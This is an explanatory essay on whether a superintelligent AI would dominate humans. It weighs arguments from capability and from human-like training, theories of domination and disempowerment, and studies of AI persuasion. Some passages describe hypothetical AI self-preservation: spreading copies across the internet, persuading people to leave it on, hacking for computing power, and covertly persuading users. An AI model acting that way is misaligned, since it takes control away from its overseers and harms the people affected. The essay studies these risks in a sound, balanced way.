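# Would a superintelligent AI dominate humans, and does building it in human image make that more likely?

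## The two arguments and the terms they use

Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether a machine far more intelligent than people would dominate them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not count, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would dominate people if it could decide their fate and they could not prevent it. One argument for expecting this is based on what a superintelligence could do, and another on the fact that today's leading systems learn largely from the writing of humans, who have a long record of dominating one another.

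Estimates of the danger differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who once called a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years reasonable and in April 2024 put the risk above 50 percent. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance" because the two went together in the history of primates. As *The Selfish Machine* reconstructs their argument, an AI could surpass people in every respect and still have no interest in ruling them. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*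 attributes the fear to science fiction.

Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* recounts that in 2026 a system of thousands of AI agents at OpenAI produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

### The argument from capability

In premises, the first argument runs as follows.

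1. Someone will build a superintelligence.
2. It will have the means to dominate humans.
3. It will have reason to use them.
4. Nothing will stop it.

Therefore a superintelligence will dominate humans.

Few people would defend an unqualified "will" in every line of the argument. If each "will" becomes "probably will", the doubts about the premises add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. Multiplying these gives the conclusion a probability of about 41 percent. Someone who only wants to know what a superintelligence would do if it existed can take the first premise as given, which raises the figure to about 51 percent.

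People who argue about AI in public reason in roughly this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the chains of reasoning behind opposed opinions of AI risk, and the version in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity appears in 14 chains from 12 speakers. In a shorter version, found in 6 chains from 4 speakers, a much more intelligent entity can predict and exploit people, so people can neither control it nor bargain with it. That version relies on the second and fourth premises and includes almost nothing about the AI's motives.

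The case for the first premise has two stages, since AI would have to reach the human level and then go past it. On the first stage, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put the chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. Many people now expect it sooner. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its present rate, though he added that it is not certain to continue (reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). On the second stage, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that nothing special happens at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing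 to the strongest within a year. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting ten times as many chips can give an AI ten times the computing power. An AI that is good at AI research could also help build a successor that would be even better at it. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, state the second premise, that an AI that was intelligent enough would be more powerful than humanity and "able to dominate it, if it wanted to". Whether it would want to is the subject of the third premise. An AI would not need a body to dominate humanity. AI systems can already send email, buy goods online (including DNA synthesis) and hire people to carry out tasks, as Russell (2023) told the United States Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*.

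### Agents, goals and reasons

The third premise depends on what counts as an agent, because only something with goals can have a reason to do anything. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which includes people, robots, software and corporations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an artificial agent more narrowly, as one that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is not much of an agent by itself. It becomes part of one when a user gives it an objective, it writes a plan, and other software carries out the plan and reports the results to it.

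A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of a blogger who wants as many subscribers as possible and so sets out to write an insightful post. The same goal can be final for one person and instrumental for another. For example, one neighbour may garden for the vegetables and another because they like gardening. The two may behave the same way until vegetables become very cheap, which gives the first neighbour less reason to garden.

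A utility function is a list of numbers that records how much an agent values each possible outcome. Take a driver on the way to a concert who gives arriving on time a value of 1, arriving late 0.4, and never arriving 0. The motorway offers an 80 percent chance of being on time and a 20 percent chance of being late. A mountain road offers a 95 percent chance of being on time and a 5 percent chance of breaking down and missing the concert. To compare the roads, the driver multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility:

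- motorway: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88
- mountain road: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

So this driver takes the mountain road. A second driver, who hardly minds being late and gives it a utility of 0.9, gets an expected utility of 0.98 for the motorway and goes that way. Both drivers have the same beliefs and calculate correctly, but they want different things. Tarsney treats an artificial agent as a maximizer of expected utility because this assumption fixes how the agent gets from goals to actions without restricting what the goals are.

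That openness matters because the third premise is supposed to hold for an AI whose final goals nobody knows. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal. For example, a machine sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is destroyed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend this reasoning to domination, since an AI that dominated humanity could pursue its other goals without human interference and whether or not humans liked it.

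The argument requires that the AI be misaligned, meaning that it has goals, or acts in ways, that the people responsible for it did not intend and would not want. The AI need not hate humans. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without bearing the ants any malice. Misalignment could arise because the designers specified the wrong objective. It could also arise because training rewards an AI for its behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training.

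The fourth premise requires two kinds of safeguard to fail, one before release and one after. On the first, Tarsney notes that the worry depends on it being hard to be confident, before an AI first gets the chance to act in the world, that training has removed an unwanted tendency. After release, people might withhold resources that the AI needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds none of these later safeguards convincing once a superintelligence exists, since it would foresee the attempt and prepare for it. Rendall and colleagues add that it could spread copies of itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on.

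### From predicting text to assisting users

Unlike the first argument, the second depends on how the AI is built, and it concerns language models in particular. A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers give it an enormous body of mostly human text, from encyclopedia pages to chat-room conversations. The network receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word. Training software compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable next time. Russell counts these adjustments in the quintillions. The network learns whatever improves its predictions, without being given rules of grammar or a list of facts. This includes a good deal about how different people think and talk,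 since a passage may come from a physicist, a swindler or a character in a novel.

After pretraining, a network continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions if a page like that usually would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and software adjusts the network towards those that score well. The scores may come from human raters, another AI model, or an automatic check on whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

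### The argument from human likeness

The second argument is shorter.

1. A superintelligence will learn from human knowledge and thought.
2. Humans often seek dominance.

Therefore it is more likely to seek dominance itself.

The argument also needs the claim that an AI trained on human text adopts human aims as well as learning about them. A historian who studies tyrants does not usually become one. Bengio and colleagues make the claim explicitly. They argue that the writers of the text were agents, and not always benign ones, so an AI that learns to imitate them should be expected to absorb "the full range of human goals", including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Russell is more guarded. He told the Senate that language models "may absorb all-too-human goals" and that nobody can tell which goals those are or when they might become active. Bengio and colleagues add that some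 well-meaning developers may deliberately give an AI a drive to preserve itself because they would like the company of something more human.

"More likely" calls for a comparison, and the natural one is with an equally capable AI that didn't learn from human examples. In the narrow case of Go, AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human in three days without seeing any human games. The second argument implies that a superintelligence trained without human examples, if one could be built, would be less inclined to dominate than one trained on a vast amount of human writing.

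The first argument can succeed even if the second fails completely. Bostrom introduced the standard example of a dangerous AI, one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which is nothing like a human goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the firmest defenders of the first argument, reject the likeness between AI and humans. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a language model to an actress who studies every drunk in a bar until she can predict each of them, but stays sober herself. Another supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, describes the AI they fear as a new kind of entity, much more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them.

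The second argument could not show on its own that a superintelligent AI would dominate humans, because it addresses only the third premise, the one about reasons. An AI might acquire Napoleon's ambition and still be a chatbot that anyone can switch off.

The likeness argument does offer an answer to Zador and LeCun. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* develops their objection, arguing that natural selection made humans selfish and aggressive, that no such process made the AI, and that people who expect it to crave power are therefore projecting their own drives onto it. A defender of the likeness argument can accept these claims about evolution and reply that the AI learns from text written by people whom natural selection shaped.

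But the same text also records a lot of restraint. People keep promises to those weaker than themselves, and they give up office when they lose elections. Free Press Journal's *AI & Morality…Are We Expecting Too Much…*, a mostly gloomy essay, still lists compassion and cooperation in the training data alongside deception and violence. *On the adolescence of technology* quotes Amodei as saying that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations", which he contrasts with the picture of an AI bent on one narrow goal. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs with good social motives probably can too, though he considers producing those motives an unsolved problem.

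This hopeful version has the same gap as the fearful one, because it needs kindness to pass from the text into the AI's own aims, just as the fearful one needs ambition to. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that either does. They grant, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, that human data gives an AI a better chance of caring about human concepts, but reply that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, who are likelier to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare but will produce neither. They think even a model that had read only the kindest things people ever wrote would just be performing kindness.

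## What it means for an AI to dominate humans

"Dominate" has at least four meanings in arguments about AI, and an AI could dominate humans in one sense but not another. To biologists, a dominant animal is one that outranks others in its group. In a conflict of interests, the dominant side gets its way. Writers on AI risk often mean disempowerment, the loss of abilities or influence that humans now have. In republican political philosophy, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, one party dominates another if it could interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does.

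Four cases help to keep these senses apart:

- A benevolent keeper is a superintelligence that runs the world and looks after people well. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said that if we are lucky, machines might "decide to keep us as pets", and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who welcomed the prospect.
- A clever staff member is more capable than the boss but doesn't want the boss's job. LeCun expects people to design AI to be like this, according to The Decoder's *Apex species*. He was still describing humans as the bosses of superintelligent AI in March 2025, as Shibu (2025) reports in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*.
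- An indifferent AI has some project of its own, say a vast computing network, and takes the land and energy that people need to live.
- In Tarsney's pizza group, some friends are ordering together. They all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree.

### Rank and winning

Two hens competing for food may fight at first, but after a few encounters one usually gives way without a fight, and biologists call the other dominant. Dominance in this sense is a settled relation between animals that keep meeting. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) recounts the philosopher Niko Kolodny's suggestion that people's dislike of being placed beneath others is partly a legacy of such pecking orders.

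LeCun's staff member has no interest in rank, but the indifferent AI needn't have any either. It takes the farmers' land without competing with them for rank. The benevolent keeper is also outside the ranking, just as someone who keeps hens is outside their pecking order. In the pizza group, everyone gives way and nobody ends up above the others.

If dominating means winning conflicts of interest, the cases look different. The indifferent AI wins every conflict, including those it hasn't noticed, while the staff member chooses to give way every time. The keeper wins if it stops people from doing something dangerous that they want to do, but if they never want to, there is no conflict. The friends have none either, because they all like the same toppings. But this definition covers only results, so a staff member that gives way because the boss could fire it counts the same as one that could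 take over the firm tomorrow but doesn't feel like it.

### Three ways to lose power

Whether humans would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it depends on the kind of power, as Bales shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and if that power is illegitimate, the person under it is disempowered. Power to do things is the capacity for a wide range of actions, and one party can gain it without another losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, but the patients can do more too.

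When people argue that an AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, they mean the power to do things. They can't conclude directly from this that humans would lose any power, because that conclusion depends on a different kind of power, which is power over people.

Bales describes three forms the loss might take. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. He contrasts this with the power of a basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter. Under disenfranchisement, humans have no influence over how civilisation develops. Rule by a human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be deciding.

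The benevolent keeper disenfranchises humans but need not incapacitate them, since they might have better food, homes and company than people have today. The indifferent AI incapacitates people without giving any orders. The staff member does neither, as long as humans actually make the decisions. Nobody in the pizza group loses anything.

Bales finds two ways to repair the argument that an AI's gain would mean humanity's loss. First, an AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to keep them from getting in its way. This would make sense only for an AI in a middle range of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI couldn't control people, and a much stronger one would have little use for their work and little to fear from them. Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from people allied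 with other AI systems, and it might get the same labour at less risk by paying wages.

Second, an AI could disempower people without controlling them, by using up resources they need, even if they were neither useful nor threatening to it. This depends on how many resources the AI's goal requires. A system whose goal is to give advice on one share trade within the next minute needs few, whereas one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, can always use more.

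Disempowerment need not be a catastrophe. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be, but his cases differ enormously. In one, humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. Humans would have no say in most of what civilisation became, but they could still live well. The AI systems might allow this because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons so destructive that Earth wasn't worth the risk. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment at all. He concludes that radical disempowerment would require much stronger assumptions about what AI systems can do and how much they want, and he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

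### Does unused power dominate?

For republicans, the clearest example of domination is slavery. A Roman slave with an easygoing master might do as he pleased all day, but only because the master allowed it. Pettit accordingly defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices more or less at will. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving the person about it. An employer who could fire people for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets them say what they like at election time. In Pettit's view, such power is clearly objectionable because it extends to basic liberties such as speaking, moving house and associating with others. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

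The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI. In Luck's account of Sparrow's argument, even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it liked, which would make it their master and them its pets. It might ask people what they wanted and listen to the answers, as a good government does, but citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. People also could not look it in the eye as equals. He concludes that because people should want to be free, they should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

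Critics of the idea that an unused power can take away someone's freedom argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. *Being Free, Feeling Free* takes up this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives an example from the political scientist Ian Shapiro. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he attacks only the black ones. Many people would say that he dominates only the black children. If so, domination depends partly on what the powerful party is inclined to do, and a reliably friendly AI might not dominate anyone.

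Pettit answers by separating two kinds of possibility. A stranger might one day gain the power to ruin you, and you should worry about that in proportion to how likely it is. If your neighbour already has that power, he dominates you now, however unlikely he is to use it. By this reasoning, an AI that nobody has built dominates nobody, but a superintelligence would dominate people as soon as it could knowingly overpower them. The bully's white classmates have less to fear than his black classmates, but they are safe only as long as his preferences stay the same.

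Another objection is that the republican definition implies that domination is everywhere. A gentle giant could hurt almost anyone he meets, and a carer could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that a power doesn't count as domination if the law or other people would punish its use. This reply works well for carers but not for a superintelligence, because on Sparrow's assumptions nobody could punish it.

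According to the encyclopedia, Pettit does not accept self-restraint as a cure for domination. He requires either an external check or a real disability, on the scale of a deep-seated neurosis. An AI's promise would not be enough, and neither would a rule in its code that it could rewrite. An AI that was unable to want to harm people, and unable to change this about itself, might meet this standard. Sparrow wonders whether something with such limits would still be an agent. Luck points out that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Luck seems right, but people would still need some way to know that the AI's limits were real and that it couldn't remove them.

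Bales mentions a different kind of restraint, in which AI systems set up institutions that limit what each of them can do to humans. Republican theorists disagree about whether that would be enough. In his earlier work, Frank Lovett argued that well-known and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people living under them had no part in making them. Pettit thinks those people must have some control over the power they live under. On his view, humans under an AI constitution they couldn't amend would still be dominated, though in a more predictable way.

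Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether this would be so bad. He says Sparrow's argument works just as well against a perfectly good God, so anyone who would like such a God to exist must reject one of the argument's premises. He also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could stop this seems better than one that couldn't. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for rightful interference, and he compares this to parents' domination of their children. The comparison is weaker than the alien example, because children grow up and leave home. Luck grants that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

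So in the republican sense, the benevolent keeper dominates people, and so does the indifferent AI, provided it knows that it could interfere with them. Whether the staff member dominates people depends on whether the boss could really fire it.

### When one party's power is another's loss

Tarsney treats power as the ability to influence outcomes, and absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. By this measure everyone in the pizza group has absolute power, because whoever asks for anchovies will get them. Since they all have this power at once, one person's power doesn't always come at another's expense.

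The friends' situation changes if they want different things and stop deferring. If Ana can make sure that the pizza has anchovies whatever Ben does, then Ben can't make sure that it has none. Tarsney calls power "at least partly rivalrous" in these circumstances, and an agent that seeks power will then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others.

This does not make power zero-sum, where every gain comes with an equal loss for someone else. If Ana and Ben agree to toss a coin, neither can secure the result they want. If the pizzeria makes half-and-half pizzas, each can have complete control of one half. Bales's case in which humans keep Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy is like the divided pizza, but with very unequal shares.

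LeCun's AI staff member and its human boss are a bit like a pizza group of two. The human has enormous power in Tarsney's sense, because the AI defers and provides whatever the human asks for. In the original group, the friends all defer to one another, and none of them could force anchovies on the others if the others stopped deferring. If the AI could stop deferring and then get its own way, it would dominate the human even while the human had a great deal of power.

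### What the capability argument requires

The first premise of the argument from capability, that someone will build a superintelligence, doesn't involve domination in any sense. The second, that it will have the means to dominate humans, concerns winning, which means the AI could get its way if its interests conflicted with theirs. If nobody could stop it either, the AI already dominates humans in the republican sense, whatever it wants. Sparrow's conclusion therefore doesn't need the third premise, about the AI's reasons, and LeCun's prediction that AI won't want the boss's job doesn't count against that conclusion.

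Most people who fear superintelligence, however, fear something worse than unused power. They need the third premise, and it has to be about disempowerment, as it is in Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. His example of permanent disempowerment is human extinction, which is much worse than losing the Milky Way and keeping Earth. The fourth premise, that nothing will stop the AI, is again about winning, since it says that humans would resist and lose. An AI could have reason to disempower people because it wants rank or because it needs their land, and none of the four premises requires it to care about rank.

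## Whether greater intelligence would give an AI the means to dominate

Humans decide how much forest gorillas keep and who may shoot them, although gorillas are far stronger than people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell uses this example to introduce the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans could keep control of their own affairs in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. If intelligence gave humans the means to dominate gorillas, it might give a superintelligence the means to dominate humans, whatever its goals.

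### How humans came to dominate gorillas

Humans were more intelligent than gorillas long before they dominated them. People with brains like ours have existed for at least 100,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they posed little threat to gorillas as a species. That changed when people had rifles, chainsaws and a world market for timber, which no one could have invented alone.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival. It compares two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an American of average intelligence living today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but almost all of that intelligence was other people's.

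The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives evidence for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one experiment he describes, two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from someone who showed them what to do. He also describes how the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They died near a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well, partly because the explorers didn't know how to prepare nardoo, a local fern that is poisonous if cooked the wrong way.

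Henrich illustrates the value of learning from others with two imaginary populations. A Genius works out a certain invention once in ten lifetimes, and a Butterfly only once in a thousand. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten, and learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time. Let p be the share of Geniuses who end up with it. A tenth invent it themselves, and each of the others learns it with probability p/2:

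p = 0.1 + 0.9 × p/2

This gives p ≈ 0.18. For the Butterflies, the chance of learning from at least one of ten friends is 1 − (1 − p/2)^10, so

p = 0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − (1 − p/2)^10)

and p ≈ 0.999. Fewer than a fifth of the Geniuses have the invention, and nearly all the Butterflies do.

An AI trained on human text is much better placed than Alice, because it starts with much of what Bob's society knows. After training a model, a company can also use the same computers to run a great many copies of it, and each copy can read what the others work out and write down. In Henrich's terms, the copies could be as likely to invent things as Geniuses and also have thousands of friends.

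Copies of an AI could also divide a job without the rivalry and misunderstanding that slow human organisations, if they had the same goal. Their goals might differ if users had given them different instructions. Copies would share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, so she thinks the mistake about individual intelligence may make little difference in the end. But she sees two advantages that AI systems might lack. The first is knowledge that isn't in any text, because people pass it on as habits or build it into machines. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the work of the factory's designers without being able to explain it. The second is a place in society. A person can own things, take a job and sign a contract, and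 people might refuse an AI all of these.

Gorillas also didn't design humans or own anything humans needed in order to think, whereas people choose how to train an AI and own the computers it runs on. And a more intelligent species doesn't always dominate a less intelligent one. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats. The gorilla problem is a good reason to take the second premise seriously, but it supports the premise much better for a large population of AI copies with access to human society than for a single clever machine.

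### Research, hacking and money

A superintelligence might gain power by inventing new technology, most obviously weapons. Grace doubts that one AI somewhat smarter than a person could do this. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She makes an exception for fields where progress depends on a few very capable people. If some problems are too hard for any human, the first AI able to solve them overtakes all of humanity at once.

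An AI can advance mathematics by reasoning alone. The 2026 AI proof on the Navier–Stokes problem is an example, though it took thousands of agents, which is closer to a research institute than to a lone genius. A superintelligence would by definition also surpass humans in chemistry and engineering, but there it would need laboratories and materials as well.

Breaking into computers takes much less equipment. Banks, power stations and data centres run on software that contains mistakes. Defenders have to fix all of them, because an attacker needs only one that works, and a successful break-in can give an AI the computing power to run more copies of itself. AI systems are already getting good at hacking, as Simon (2026) notes in passing in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. But defenders can use AI to search their code for mistakes before anyone else sees it, and can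 keep the most important machines off the network. A superintelligence would be most dangerous here if it were much more capable than whatever the defenders were using.

Money would let an AI buy equipment and labour that it couldn't easily seize. It might get some through trading, fraud or ordinary work. Grace doubts that ordinary work would make it rich, since the payment would probably go to the AI's owner. An AI that wrote advertisements might at most be able to add a line that served its own ends. But an AI could control money without owning it. A finance director decides how to spend far more money than she will ever have, and a firm could give that job to an AI.

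### Persuasion and knowledge of people

An AI that can't do something itself might persuade a person to do it, and pretraining prepares it well for this. The training text includes sales letters, negotiations, confessions and many quarrels. To predict how a quarrel continues, a network has to learn what flatters people, what makes them angry and what makes them give in. It also learns how offices work and which excuses people accept. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who studies drunks without becoming one, and what she learns would probably help her persuade them.

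An equally capable AI that had learned only from physics and from games against itself would have to find all this out by trial and error, and people might notice its attempts. So learning from human text gives an AI more means of dominating people, even if it doesn't affect what the AI wants.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI already is. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

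The human persuaders had every encouragement. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI still moved opinion further than every group:

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead in points |
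|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups and conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

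So the AI's knowledge of the subject helped it most, and insight into the particular person may have mattered less. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailoring messages to individuals added little to one generic message. It also found little benefit from conversation, but in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, talking with an AI shifted people's views 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message it had written.

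It is unclear how much it helps to warn people that an AI will try to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, found that the effect was much weaker when the AI could not use evidence, but not detectably weaker when participants knew that it would try to persuade them. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on political issues, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gave people some protection.

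In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversations could change what people do, which is harder than changing what they say they think. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

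These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on their donations.

An AI could try to make up for this by talking to people every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a version of that idea on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard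 deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to talk to it. When one firm sent 3 million campaign texts, only about 35,000 conversations followed, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

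Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. The American midterm elections of 2026 seem to support this, though they are a poor test. Campaigns spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans, and the Democrats won easily, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. But many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe, they weren't conversations, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without them.

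A superintelligence that wanted to win over a whole country would also have to get people's attention. But it might need to persuade only a few people, such as an engineer who can change its permissions or a manager who can approve a purchase, and they might talk to it all day at work. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk a careful person into something dangerous, which is a much bigger request than donating a pound or less to charity.

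### Authority that people hand over

People could hand power to an AI without it having to seize that power or persuade them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even if AI improved gradually and no AI systems conspired to gain power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
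2. It is also because these systems need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, competition pushes firms and governments to use it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't.
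4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. The deliberate controls weaken too, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves nothing.
5. Losses in one area lead to losses in another. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which brings them more profits.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

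The second step is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a large society that could do without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues point out that pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century. The closest existing comparison is a state that lives off its oil, which depends less on its citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the AI economy to give everyone an income would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because people would then depend for their living on a state that did not need them for anything. They also describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than ever and culture flourishes, but most economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with humans. In Bales's terms, humanity would be disenfranchised long before it was incapacitated. This could happen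 without any particular AI being able to decide people's fate, so humans could be disempowered without being dominated by an AI, although a state that no longer needed its citizens might well dominate them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies resist sliding towards disaster. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the slide worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who see their influence shrinking form movements, demand laws and sometimes riot. They may act long before AI can replace them, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can empty it while it is still sound. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

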